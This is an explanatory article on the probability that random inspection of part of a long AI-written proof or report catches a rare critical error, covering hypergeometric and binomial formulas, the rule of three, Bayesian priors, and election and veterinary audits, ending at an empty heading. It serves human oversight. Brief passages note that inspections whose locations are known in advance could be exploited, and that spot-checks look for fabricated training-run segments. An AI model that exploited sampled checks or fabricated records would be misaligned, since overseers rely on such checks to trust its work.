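# The probability that random inspection catches a rare critical error in a long output

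## What random inspection of a long output involves

Random inspection means checking a randomly chosen part of an output that is too long to check in full, and using that part to draw a conclusion about the whole. People who oversee artificial intelligence (AI) systems rely on it because these systems now write proofs and research reports faster than experts can review them. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from this mismatch. Suppose an AI model writes a 400-step proof, and an error in one step invalidates the whole proof. A reader with limited time picks 40 steps at random and checks each of them perfectly. The chance that the bad step is among the 40 is 40/400, or 10%, so the reader has a 90% chance of missing the error.

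### Terms

A segment is the unit that a checker examines, such as one step of a proof or one factual claim in a report. The output has N segments, D of which are bad, and the checker examines n segments. The sampling fraction is f = n/N, which is 0.1 in the example. Errors are sparse when D is much smaller than N, such as 1 bad segment in 400. In a random inspection, every segment has the same chance of being chosen. A clean sample is a random inspection that finds no error. Certifying an output means establishing, at a stated level of confidence, that it contains no critical error.

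A critical error is one that by itself makes the whole output wrong or unfit for its use; most mistakes are milder. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked experts to judge 888 AI-written proofs and separate fatal errors, which invalidate the overall reasoning, from recoverable ones such as slips of notation. The experts had to read each proof to the end, because minor slips often come before a fatal error. A grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) similarly distinguishes a critical error, which breaks the logical chain, from a "justification gap", where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete.

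Whether an error is critical depends on what the output is for. Nie and colleagues point out that an error nobody minds in a proof sketch could cause a severe accident in a production system. A single, very small error can be critical. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), one sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three mathematical manuscripts in October 2026.

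Plenty of AI output contains many errors. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), human experts graded 1,860 steps from 200 AI solutions to competition mathematics problems and marked 780, or 42%, as wrong. Anyone who checks a handful of steps from work like that will probably find a wrong one. Random inspection gets harder as the output gets better, because a handful of steps from a proof with one wrong step in 400 is unlikely to include the error.

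A reader can sample steps with or without replacement. Without replacement, no step is drawn twice, so 40 draws from a 400-step proof give 40 different steps and a 10% chance of hitting the one bad step. With replacement, steps can repeat, so 40 draws reach only about 38 different steps on average, and the chance drops to about 9.5%. The difference grows with the sample. 400 draws without replacement cover the entire proof, while 400 draws with replacement still leave a 37% chance of missing the bad step. Random inspection here always means sampling without replacement, because a perfect checker gains nothing from seeing the same step again.

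### Estimation and certification

A checker may want to estimate what share of the segments is wrong, or to certify that no segment is fatally wrong. People often use the same sample for both, but a sample that gives a good estimate can be nearly useless for certification.

A second example, used alongside the 400-step proof, is a research report that makes 300 factual claims, three of which are false, for an error rate of 1%. A reader who checks 30 claims at random will find between zero and three false ones, and so will estimate the error rate at 0%, 3.3%, 6.7% or 10%. None of these is exact, but 0% and 3.3% are close enough for someone choosing between this system and another that gets a fifth of its claims wrong. Over many reports, the estimates will also average out to the true rate. But they don't help a doctor who is about to act on this report if one of the three false claims is the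 dose of a drug.

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested how well random sampling can estimate the accuracy of long summaries. Human raters judged whether the source text supported each clause-sized unit in 120 summaries, and the researchers then drew random subsets of those judgments to simulate partial checks. With half of the units, the ranking of the summaries by accuracy stayed close to the ranking from the full check (Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means the same order), but the spread between raters' scores rose by 30–40%. The researchers caution that partial checking may fail to reveal problems in summaries with very few errors. They could set this limitation aside because the summaries they studied were full of errors, but it is the central problem when errors are rare.

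Recent work on AI outputs uses small random samples mainly for estimation. In *DEER* (2025), two evaluators checked 100 randomly selected claims from AI-written research reports, and their verdicts served as the reference for measuring an automatic fact-checker's performance. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge sorted machine-written proofs by how they differed from human ones. Two experts reviewed every error the judge reported, but only a random 18 of the 371 proofs it classed as taking a genuinely different route. A sample of 18 can give a rough idea of how reliable the classification is, but very little information about whether a particular proof among the other 353 contains a mistake.

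Certification matters for a proof because its conclusion depends on every step the argument uses. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) describes how one wrong assertion in the middle can make the whole argument unsound even when all the later reasoning is valid step by step. A proof with 399 correct steps out of 400 is 99.75% correct by step count but does not establish its conclusion. In the grades from Pandit and colleagues, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right from beginning to end.

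For a routine summary, the main question is usually how to estimate the share of false claims. That share is a fair measure of quality because the claims are largely independent, so a false one leaves the others as useful as before, though Krishna and colleagues note that some units in a medical summary matter far more than others. The 300-claim report is somewhere in between, since a false claim might be a stray date or the finding on which the recommendation rests. In the calculations that follow, each of its three false claims counts as serious enough that the reader would want to find it.

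### Why people check only a part

Reviewers check a random sample of steps mainly to save time. At five minutes a step, checking all of a 400-step proof would take about 33 hours. Checking 40 steps would take a little over three hours, which a busy expert might agree to.

Five minutes is an assumption, and measured times vary widely with the material. The grading by Pandit and colleagues took over 500 hours for 1,860 steps, including several rounds of review, or about 16 minutes a step. Human annotators for *MUCH* (2025), a set of AI-written claims for testing detectors of false statements, got through roughly 350 claims an hour. Raters in one of the *LongEval* experiments took a median of 41 seconds per unit. The table applies these rates to the two running examples.

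| Source of the rate | Time per segment | Output | Full check | One tenth of the segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 5 minutes | 400-step proof | 33 hours | 3.3 hours |
| Pandit and colleagues | 16 minutes | 400-step proof | 108 hours | 11 hours |
| *MUCH* | 10 seconds | 300-claim report | 51 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Krishna and colleagues | 41 seconds | 300-claim report | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes |

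The figures in the last column are probably too low. Raters in the same *LongEval* experiment spent a median of 116 seconds on each of the first five units, nearly three times their overall median, because they first had to learn the source. An inspector who checks only a small sample still spends most of that learning time, but checks few units at the faster pace that follows.

The report rows also assume simple claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied reports on specialist research questions. Such reports may contain hundreds of claims, and they found that one difficult claim could take hours to settle. They judged a full check infeasible and gave their experts 40 claims from each report, but the project still used more than 400 expert-hours. They chose the claims by importance and risk, so this was not random inspection as defined above.

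Mathematicians face the same pressure. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026), a proof developed with AI systems, is a preliminary report. It states that nobody has yet independently checked all of its long arguments line by line.

Random choice is particularly appealing when nothing in the output hints at where an error might be. In *The Checking Problem*, a small study of document work in financial services, Ahuja (2026) calculated how much of an AI tool's output a person must review to keep the remaining errors below 1% of all items. The figure was 100% for tools that did not state how confident they were in their answers, because the reviewer had no grounds for skipping anything. It fell to 49% when the tools had to cite sources and state their confidence. Random sampling spreads the reviewer's limited time evenly over the output, but gives no grounds for skipping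 the rest.

Ratings of AI outputs also affect later outputs, because developers use them in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score highly more likely. Pandit and colleagues observe that human experts cannot audit every attempt, so developers need automatic verifiers to score them. Those verifiers can learn from human ratings. Kong and colleagues trained one on roughly 2,000 expert annotations, rewarding it when its verdict and reasons agreed with the experts'. Human judgments about a small set of proofs can therefore influence the scores of a much larger set. If a rater passes a flawed proof because the sample missed the fatal step, training rewards the flaw, as discussed further under training on sampled checks.

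### Assumptions of the basic model

The figure of 10% rests on four assumptions, one of which is that an output divides into segments a person can count. In practice, N depends on where people choose to cut the output. Krishna and colleagues found that sentences held too much information, so they split them into smaller units. Huang and colleagues kept whole sentences and treated a sentence as unsupported if any part of it was unsupported.

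The number of bad segments also depends on whether steps that rely on an earlier mistake are counted. The graders in *Hard2Verify* marked such steps as wrong, so one slip at step 50 could produce dozens of bad steps. The running example counts only the step that contains the original mistake, so D is 1. This is the right count for a checker who sees steps one at a time, because a later step that follows correctly from a false premise looks correct on its own.

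In the model, every segment also has the same chance of selection, which excludes the common habit of reading from the top until time runs out. In the fairly short solutions that Pandit and colleagues studied, AI models tended to start correctly and go wrong after a few steps, so a reader who checked only the opening would have seen the part least likely to contain errors.

A third assumption is that the error lies within one segment, which is not true of some failures. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee describe an AI attempt at a research problem in geometry in which the model showed correctly that it could smooth a surface near each of its corners, but never checked that the separate smoothings were compatible where they met. A checker who examined every step in isolation would find no error, because the missing argument is not in any of them.

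Finally, the basic model has a checker always recognise a bad segment when examining it. The probability of recognising one is the checker's sensitivity, s, so here s = 1. The model also leaves out false alarms, in which a checker marks a correct segment as wrong. Later sections relax the assumptions that the checker is perfect and that the error sits in one place. Until then, the checker finds the error exactly when its segment is drawn, so the probability of finding it can be calculated by counting the possible samples.

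## The probability that the sample includes the error

Suppose a report makes five claims, claims 4 and 5 are false, and a reader checks two claims at random. The ten possible pairs are equally likely, and three of them (1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3) contain only true claims. The reader therefore has a 3/10 chance of missing both false claims and a 7/10 chance of finding at least one.

The same counting works for an output of any length. Let C(a, b) stand for the number of ways to choose b items from a, so that C(5, 2) = 10. A checker who examines n of N segments can draw C(N, n) different samples. A sample misses every bad segment only when all n of its segments come from the N − D good ones, and there are C(N − D, n) samples of that kind. Therefore:

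chance of missing all D bad segments = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

detection probability = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

This is a hypergeometric probability, which applies to samples taken without replacement from a finite collection. Aslam, Popa and Rivest use it in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit* to calculate how many voting precincts officials should recount by hand after an election. They assume, as the basic model here does, that every test gives the right answer.

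The formula also assumes that the sample is drawn at random. LibreTexts' *Sampling to Detect Disease*, a chapter of a veterinary textbook, warns that the confidence a sample provides can't be quantified without formal random selection. The timing of the draw matters too if whoever produced the output could exploit knowing in advance which parts will be inspected. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) describe a system for verifying that a scientist trained a neural network as claimed. After the scientist commits to a record of the training run, the verifier picks segments of it using newly generated random numbers.

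### One bad segment

With one bad segment, the probability of missing it is C(N − 1, n)/C(N, n). Since C(N − 1, n) is (N − 1)!/(n!(N − 1 − n)!) and C(N, n) is N!/(n!(N − n)!), the ratio simplifies to (N − n)/N, the share of the output that nobody checks. The detection probability is therefore n/N, the sampling fraction f.

For the 400-step proof, 40 checks give a probability of 40/400, or 10%, as before. A reader who wants a 95% chance of finding the error needs to check 380 steps, since 380/400 is 0.95. At the assumed five minutes a step, that takes nearly 32 hours, compared with about 33 for the whole proof.

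Each step the reader checks, from the first to the 380th, adds a quarter of a percentage point to the probability that the sample includes the error. To have an even chance of finding it, the reader has to check half the proof.

Changing the size of the segments doesn't help. Suppose the reader divides the same proof into 40 blocks of ten steps and reads four random blocks from start to finish. The wrong step is in one of the 40 blocks, so the chance of reading it is 4/40, or 10% again.

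### Several bad segments

The 300-claim report has three false claims, and the reader checks 30. The formula gives the probability of missing all three as C(297, 30)/C(300, 30), but both numbers are enormous. Aslam and colleagues point out that swapping the roles of the checked items and the bad items leaves the probability unchanged, which makes the calculation easier.

Suppose the reader has already picked 30 of the 300 positions in the report, and the three false claims then fall into positions at random. The first lands on an unchecked position with probability 270/300. If it does, 269 of the remaining 299 positions are unchecked, so the second lands on one with probability 269/299. If both do, the probability for the third is 268/298. Multiplying the three fractions gives 0.728, so the reader misses all three about 73% of the time and finds at least one about 27% of the time.

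For a 95% chance that the sample includes the error, the reader must check 189 of the 300 claims, or 63% of the report. If u claims stay unchecked, the same product gives a miss probability of u(u − 1)(u − 2) divided by 300 × 299 × 298, which is 26,730,600. This probability is at most 5% when the numerator is at most 1,336,530. The numerator is 1,330,890 for u = 111 and 1,367,520 for u = 112, so the reader can leave at most 111 claims unchecked.

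The table gives exact results for the 400-step proof with different numbers of bad steps.

| Bad steps (D) | Detection with 40 checks | Checks needed for 95% | Share of the proof | Checks needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 380 | 95% | 396 |
| 2 | 19.0% | 311 | 78% | 360 |
| 3 | 27.2% | 253 | 63% | 314 |
| 5 | 41.1% | 180 | 45% | 240 |
| 10 | 65.6% | 103 | 26% | 146 |

A sample is more likely to include a bad step when the proof has more of them. If the proof has ten bad steps instead of one, the probability that a 40-step sample includes at least one rises from 10% to about 66%. The proof would need 28 bad steps for that probability to reach 95%.

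The 95% level is a convention. The US Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) recommends it for most disease surveys, but its *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables* suggests a higher level for frequent sampling. If inspectors sample 100 shipments a month, a 95% level allows up to five missed detections, and a 99% level allows one. The same reasoning applies to a team that reviews AI outputs every day. For a proof with one bad step, moving from 95% to 99% requires only 16 more checks, because the 95% level already requires checking nearly every step.

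### Finding one error and finding all of them

The detection probability is the chance of finding at least one bad segment, which is little guide to the chance of finding the rest. When the reader checks 30 of the report's 300 claims, three of which are false, the chance of drawing exactly one false claim is 24.5%, exactly two is 2.6%, and all three is 0.09%, or about 1 in 1,100. If one of the three is the dose of a drug, the chance that the sample includes it is 10%, because every claim has a 30/300 chance of selection however many others are false.

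With 189 checks, the reader has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three false claims but only a 25% chance of finding all three. Raising the chance of finding all three to 95% takes 295 checks.

Whether finding one error is enough depends on what the reader does next. In the election audits that Aslam and colleagues describe, one bad precinct would typically lead officials to investigate more widely, so one is enough. The same is true for a reader who rejects the report, or checks all of it, after finding one false claim. A reader who corrects that claim and moves on will probably leave the others in place.

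The positions of the errors don't affect the chance of finding one if the reader draws claims one at a time, but they do if the reader draws whole pages, which is often more convenient. Suppose the report has 30 pages with ten claims on each, and the reader checks all 30 claims on three random pages. If the three false claims are on different pages, the chance of finding at least one is 28%. If they are all on the same page, the chance falls to 10%, the same as for a single error, because the reader has to pick that page.

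### Drawing with replacement

Many people use a simpler formula that assumes sampling with replacement. If a fraction p of the segments is bad, and each draw comes from the full set, every draw has a chance of 1 − p of producing a good segment. The draws are independent, so the chance that all n are good is (1 − p)^n, and the detection probability is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

This is the binomial form, which is popular because it needs only the error rate and the number of draws, not N. Nguyen and colleagues use it for spot-checks in which a verifier re-runs random segments of a training run to look for fabricated ones. They present the result as a minimum, which is correct for a verifier who never draws the same segment twice, because each good segment removed raises the share of bad ones among those that remain. In the report, the first claim drawn has a 3/300 chance of being false. If the first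 29 are all true, the 30th has a 3/271 chance.

The binomial form is close to the exact value for small samples. With 30 checks and an error rate of 1%, it gives a detection probability of 26.0% for the report, while the exact value is 27.2%.

The binomial form can be badly wrong for large samples. A 95% chance of detection at an error rate of 1% requires 0.99^n to be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05/ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07, which rounds up to 299 checks. The exact answer for the report is 189, so a reader who relied on the binomial form would check 110 more claims than necessary. The reader would also put the detection probability at about 95% when it is actually 100%, because checking 299 different claims leaves only one unchecked and three are false.

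The difference is greatest for a single error. If one claim in 300 is false, the binomial form requires 898 draws for a 95% chance of detection, nearly three times the number of claims in the report. A reader who never checks the same claim twice needs 285. Most of the extra draws land on claims already checked.

When several people check the same output without coordinating, they repeat some of each other's checks. Suppose ten reviewers each choose their own random 40 steps from the 400-step proof. Each has a 90% chance of missing the bad step, so all ten miss it with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. Together they do 400 checks and have a 65% chance of finding the error. Splitting the proof between them would take the same amount of work and make them certain to find it, provided that each recognises errors perfectly.

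In all these cases the binomial form leads to too much checking, which wastes time but is otherwise harmless. Reusing a sample size from one output for another is more dangerous. Because N does not appear in the formula, 299 checks can look sufficient for a text of any length. Aslam and colleagues use well-mixed sand to explain why this is true for a fixed error rate. If a given fraction of the grains is black, a handful is enough to find a black one, whether the sand fills a cup or covers a beach. A handful is not enough if the whole beach has only one black grain. Similarly, in a report of 2,000 claims with one false claim, the error rate is 0.05%, and 299 checks find the error only 15% of the time.

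They also give a rule of thumb for drawing with replacement at 95% confidence, which is to take 3N/D draws, enough to expect three bad items. This gives 120 draws for ten bad steps in 400, not far above the exact 103, and 1,200 draws for one bad step in 400.

### Approximations that work for sparse errors

A better shortcut comes from the product used for the report. The factors 270/300, 269/299 and 268/298 are all close to 0.9, the share of claims that the reader leaves unchecked. Replacing each factor with 1 − f gives a miss probability of about (1 − f)^D and a detection probability of about:

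1 − (1 − f)^D

For the report, this gives 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, compared with the exact 27.2%. The shortcut is exact for one error but slightly underestimates detection for more than one, because the later factors are a little smaller than the first.

Like the binomial form, this shortcut is an approximation. It allows two errors to fall on the same segment, which would rarely happen with three errors among 300 segments, whereas the binomial form allows the checker to draw the same segment twice, which would happen often in a large sample. The shortcut is therefore the natural choice when errors are sparse.

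Statisticians have long relied on this shortcut. In *Calculation of Hypergeometric Sample Sizes*, Leech used it in 1970 for the safety testing of foot-and-mouth vaccine. Testers examined part of each batch for live virus and needed a sample large enough that a negative result would mean little or no virus in the rest. Leech described the shortcut as a very close approximation, accurate enough for many purposes, that could be solved without a computer program.

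Solving the shortcut for the sample size at confidence c gives n ≈ N(1 − (1 − c)^(1/D)). For the report at 95%, this is 300 × 0.6316, which rounds up to 190, one more than necessary. Aslam and colleagues derived a small correction:

n ≈ (N − (D − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/D)), rounded up

Each factor in the product has the form 1 − n/(N − k), where k runs from 0 to D − 1. The shortcut replaces every denominator with N, the largest of them. Aslam and colleagues correct this by using the average denominator, N − (D − 1)/2, and show that the resulting sample is never too small.

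For the report, D is 3 and c is 0.95, so the first bracket is 299 and the second is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 0.6316. The product is 188.8, which rounds up to the exact answer of 189. The formula also reproduces all ten sample sizes in the table for the 400-step proof, at both confidence levels.

Aslam and colleagues intended the formula for election officials with a pocket calculator. They prove that it never exceeds the smallest sufficient sample by more than three for confidence levels up to 99.75%. In their tests on collections of up to 10,000 items, with confidence levels up to 99%, it was never more than one too large. LibreTexts applies the same formula to a herd of 1,000 pigs in which ten have a disease, and gets 258 tests for 95% confidence and 367 for 99%. APHIS uses a version with an extra term for tests that sometimes miss an infected animal, a complication that also arises in the later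 experiments on human and AI checkers.

### Fixed counts and fixed fractions

People who inspect outputs regularly tend to adopt a rule, such as "check 40 segments" or "check 10%". For a 400-step proof, both rules mean checking 40 steps, but the numbers differ for longer or shorter outputs. The table gives the detection probability for each rule, first when the output has one bad segment and then when 1% of its segments are bad.

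| | N = 100 | N = 400 | N = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bad segment, 40 checks | 40% | 10% | 2% |
| One bad segment, 10% of segments | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% of segments bad, 40 checks | 40% | 34.5% | 33.4% |
| 1% of segments bad, 10% of segments | 10% | 34.5% | 88.0% |

When there is one error, the probability that a fixed number of checks finds it falls as the output grows. Checking a fixed fraction keeps the probability at 10%, but the number of checks rises from 10 to 200. Neither rule comes near 95%, which would take 95, 380 and 1,900 checks at the three lengths.

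When errors increase in proportion to length, checking a fixed number of segments gives more consistent results than checking a fixed fraction. Forty checks are almost as likely to include an error in 2,000 segments as in 400, and the probability never falls below 33.1%, however long the output. A fixed fraction checks too few segments in short outputs and many more in long ones. Reaching a 95% probability at this error rate takes 95, 211 and 277 checks at the three lengths, and never more than 299 at any length.

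Election researchers have mostly considered the second case. McCarthy, Stanislevic and colleagues (2007), in *Percentage-based versus SAFE Vote Tabulation Auditing*, compared recounting 60 precincts with recounting 10% of them when 8% of all precincts had miscounts. In jurisdictions of 100 to 1,000 precincts, the 60-precinct sample always had at least a 99% chance of including a miscount. The 10% sample had less than a 60% chance in a jurisdiction of 100 precincts, where it covered only ten. They concluded that no fixed percentage is a suitable rule, since the same percentage is wasteful in some elections and inadequate in others. They also warned against always using 60, because miscounts in far fewer than 8% of precincts can change the result of a close race.

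APHIS gives an example of each case, using a test that detects 86% of infected animals. To find at least one of ten infected animals with 95% confidence, inspectors need to test 59 animals in a herd of 200 and 300 in a herd of 1,000, or about 30% of each herd. If instead 10% of the herd is infected, they need to test 33 animals, whether the herd has 1,000 animals or 100,000.

Inspecting a fixed fraction of the output therefore detects errors reliably only when there are at least a certain number of them, while inspecting a fixed number of segments does so only when the error rate is high enough. Aslam and colleagues apply this to laws that require officials to audit 1% of precincts. By their rule of thumb, a 1% sample has a 95% chance of including a bad precinct only if at least 300 precincts are bad. For a 10% sample, the shortcut formula gives 29 bad segments. A critical error in a proof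 may be the only one there, in which case a fixed-fraction sample detects it with probability equal to the fraction inspected.

### How many errors to plan for

The required sample size depends heavily on D, which the inspector does not know. Other fields have reasons to assume that D is well above one. In elections, the reason is the margin of victory. Aslam and colleagues consider a candidate who wins by 1% in a county with 400 precincts. They assume that nobody would dare change more than 20% of the votes in any precinct, so reversing the result would take at least ten bad precincts. Officials can then plan for D = 10 and recount 103 precincts. This argument fails in a nearly tied race, where McCarthy and colleagues accept that only a complete recount may be enough.

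LibreTexts notes that infectious diseases spread, so a herd that has the disease will usually contain more than one sick animal. Sampling can therefore be useful to a vet, even though proving that no animal is infected would mean testing almost the whole herd.

Neither reassurance applies to a proof. A single wrong step can invalidate it, and the steps that build on the mistake may look correct to a checker. Unless there is evidence that errors come in groups, the safe assumption is D = 1, the first row of the table.

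Reports are harder to judge, but *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) provides some relevant data. Four AI agents wrote 1,440 memos about company results, and an automatic verifier compared 77,272 claims from the memos with the companies' official disclosures. Depending on the agent, the disclosures directly contradicted 1.2% to 1.8% of the claims, and 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

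These results also show that an average error rate can mislead about how many memos contain errors. Codex, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had an error rate of 1.77% and wrote about 63 claims per memo. If its errors were independent, the binomial formula would predict at least one in about 68% of its memos. Only 37% had one, because many of the errors were concentrated in a few bad memos, including 25 with six or more errors each. Luo and colleagues give the binomial formula but decline to predict from it because errors may cluster.

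Clustering makes the bad memos easier for an inspector to catch and leaves the others as hard to catch as before. Memos from another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were closer to the worst case. The verifier found 204 contradicted claims in 145 of them, so at least 86 memos had exactly one.

The true number of errors per memo may be higher. Human reviewers confirmed 188 of 200 contradictions the verifier had reported, but the paper leaves blank the results of its audit of claims the verifier passed. The verifier could also leave false statements about later events unresolved, because the disclosures for the period did not contradict them. Based on the available counts, a reader would have to check 46 of the 48 claims in a typical DeepSeek memo to have a 95% chance of finding the one contradicted claim.

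## What a sample with no errors in it proves

Suppose a reader checks 40 random steps of the 400-step proof and finds them all correct. The proof may be flawless, or the 360 unchecked steps may include bad ones. The reader can reason from a clean sample in two standard ways. A confidence bound gives the largest number of bad steps that could plausibly have escaped the check. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the proof is flawed, but only if the reader can say how probable a flaw was before the check.

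### The rule of three

The bound is easiest to derive from the binomial form, in which n draws are all good with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the error rate p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is approximately 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 40 clean draws, the rule gives a bound of 7.5%, and the exact bound is 7.2%.

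Doctors use the rule of three for complications that have not happened yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read about a complication rate of zero, or who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for medical imaging that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. By the rule, its risk could still be as high as 1.8%. The old agent's known risk is 0.15%, so 167 patients are far too few to show that the new one is as safe.

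Aslam and colleagues derived a version of the bound for sampling without replacement. It is their sample-size formula with the checked and bad items swapped:

D ≈ (N − (n − 1)/2) × (1 − 0.05^(1/n))

For 40 checks in 400 steps, the limit is about 380.5 × 0.0722, or 27.5 bad steps. An exact count also puts it between 27 and 28, since a random 40-step sample would miss every bad step 5.2% of the time if the proof had 27 of them and 4.7% of the time if it had 28. At 95% confidence, finding no errors in 40 steps is therefore compatible with up to 27 bad steps in the proof, or nearly 7% of it.

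| Steps checked, all correct | Most bad steps compatible with the result at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 40 | 27 |
| 100 | 10 |
| 200 | 4 |
| 360 | 1 |
| 380 | 0 |

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If a proof has 28 or more bad steps, a 40-step sample will include at least one of them at least 95% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that this particular proof has 27 or fewer.

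For the 300-claim report, a sample of 30 claims with no errors also gives an upper limit of 27 false claims. The limit is the same because both samples cover a tenth of the output, so the chance of missing all D errors is about 0.9^D in each case. If the output were much longer, an error-free sample of a tenth of it would give an upper limit of at most 28.

Broad (1944) gives a general form of this result for draws with replacement. If a bag contains m non-white counters and the number of draws is k times the total number of counters, the chance of drawing only white ones approaches e^(−km) as the total increases.

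In the table, the bound reaches zero only when the reader has checked 380 steps. A reader could accept lower confidence instead, but if the proof has one bad step, a 40-step sample misses it 90% of the time. Forty clean steps therefore give only 10% confidence that the proof has no errors, and in general the confidence equals the fraction of steps checked. Aslam and colleagues acknowledge the same point about elections, where finding out whether any fraud occurred would require testing every precinct.

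Treating the upper bound as an estimate is also a mistake. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who tested positive for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 other babies had correctly tested negative. The baby's chance of having the disorder was just under 2% with the rule of three's upper bound as the false-positive rate, and 5.3% with their best estimate of that rate. The higher false-positive rate made a dangerous condition look less likely, even though choosing it seemed cautious.

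### The probability that a fatal step remains

Many readers would rather know how likely the proof is to be wrong. Let π be the probability, before the check, that the proof contains exactly one fatal step, and assume that otherwise it contains none. If there is a fatal step, the sample misses it with probability 1 − f. If there is none, the sample is certain to be clean. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a fatal step after a clean sample is:

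π(1 − f) / (π(1 − f) + 1 − π) = π(1 − f) / (1 − πf)

The table shows how little this changes until the reader has checked most of the proof.

| Probability of a fatal step before the check (π) | After a clean 10% | After a clean 50% | After a clean 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 82% | 47% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

A clean sample multiplies the odds that the proof contains a fatal step by 1 − f, the share of steps left unchecked. If the odds start even, finding no errors in 40 of the 400 steps lowers them to 0.9 to 1, a probability of 47%. To bring the probability below 5%, the reader would have to find no errors in 379 steps, almost as many as the 380 that must be checked for a 95% chance of detection.

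A clean sample is stronger evidence against several errors than against one. Suppose a reader thinks the 300-claim report is equally likely to have three false claims or none. Thirty checks would miss all three about 73% of the time, so a clean sample lowers the probability of false claims from 50% to 42%.

The best source for the value of π is a record of similar outputs. Of the Codex investment memos that Luo and colleagues analysed, 37% contained a contradicted claim, so a reader of such a memo might start with π at 37%. If a bad memo had just one such claim, checking a tenth of the memo and finding no error would lower the probability that the memo contains one to about 35%.

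### When the number of errors is unknown

A reader with no such record might treat every possible number of bad steps, from 0 to 400, as equally likely. Statisticians call these probabilities a uniform prior because they are equal and are assigned before seeing the data. Pierre-Simon Laplace used a uniform prior in the 18th century to derive his rule of succession. By this rule, if n trials have all succeeded, the next one will succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 40 correct steps, that probability is 41/42, or 97.6%.

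In 1918 the English philosopher C. D. Broad repeated the analysis for a finite collection, such as balls in an urn. He got the same answer for the next draw, and also worked out the chance that the entire collection is good. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, gives a short proof:

- Before the check, all N + 1 possible numbers of bad segments are equally likely, so the chance that all N segments are good is 1/(N + 1).
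- A random sample of n segments is equally likely to contain any number of bad ones from 0 to n, so the chance that it is clean is 1/(n + 1).
- If all N segments are good, the sample must be clean. The chance that all N are good, given a clean sample, is therefore 1/(N + 1) divided by 1/(n + 1), which is (n + 1)/(N + 1).

Suppose a reader checks 40 of a proof's 400 steps at random and finds no errors. If every possible number of wrong steps was equally likely beforehand, the probability that the whole proof is correct is now 41/401, or 10.2%. The reader can be almost sure that the next step is correct and still think the proof very likely contains a mistake.

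Broad's result troubled philosophers who hoped that probability theory could justify induction, the practice of inferring general laws from observed cases. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan had already made the same point in 1847, when he wrote that if 100 cases fit a law and 1,000 remain unexamined, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest fitting it. He accepted that this was "at variance with all our notions" and explained that in practice people also rely on other knowledge.

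The uniform prior is a strange starting point for a proof, because it implies that, on average, 200 of the 400 steps are wrong. The chance of a flawless proof starts at 1 in 401, and 40 clean steps raise it about 41-fold, to 10.2%. Nearly all of that increase comes from ruling out proofs with many bad steps. After the clean sample, the chance of exactly one bad step is 9.2%, almost as high as the chance of none.

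Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys responded to Broad by giving the general law a probability of its own, and in 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane turned this idea into a formula. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, explain it by giving the law a starting probability of one half and spreading the other half evenly over all possible rates of exceptions. After n cases that fit, the probability of the law is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Laplace gave this figure as the probability that the next case fits, but here it is the probability that every case fits. The version for 400 steps gives a slightly higher figure, 97.9% after 40 clean steps.

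The same clean sample therefore supports very different conclusions, depending on the prior:

| Prior | Chance of no bad steps before the check | After 40 clean steps | After 200 | After 360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of bad steps from 0 to 400, equally likely | 0.2% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Half on none, half on exactly one | 50% | 53% | 67% | 91% |
| Half on none, half spread evenly over 1 to 400 | 50% | 97.9% | 99.8% | 99.97% |

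The last two priors both give the proof an even chance of being flawless, but they differ in how many bad steps they assume a flawed proof has. If flawed proofs usually have dozens or hundreds of bad steps, 40 checks will expose nearly all flawed proofs, so a clean sample is strong evidence that the proof is flawless. If they have only one bad step, 40 checks will miss nine out of ten flawed proofs.

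Wagenmakers and colleagues also consider priors between these extremes. They measure the evidence by the Bayes factor, the number by which the data multiply the odds in favour of the law. If the alternative makes all exception rates equally likely, 40 clean cases give a Bayes factor of 41. If it is instead a prior of the same family in which exceptions average 1%, their formula gives only 1.4. The 98% in the table therefore doesn't help someone worried about sparse errors, because it is based on a prior under which sparse errors are unlikely.

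### When a small sample is reasonable

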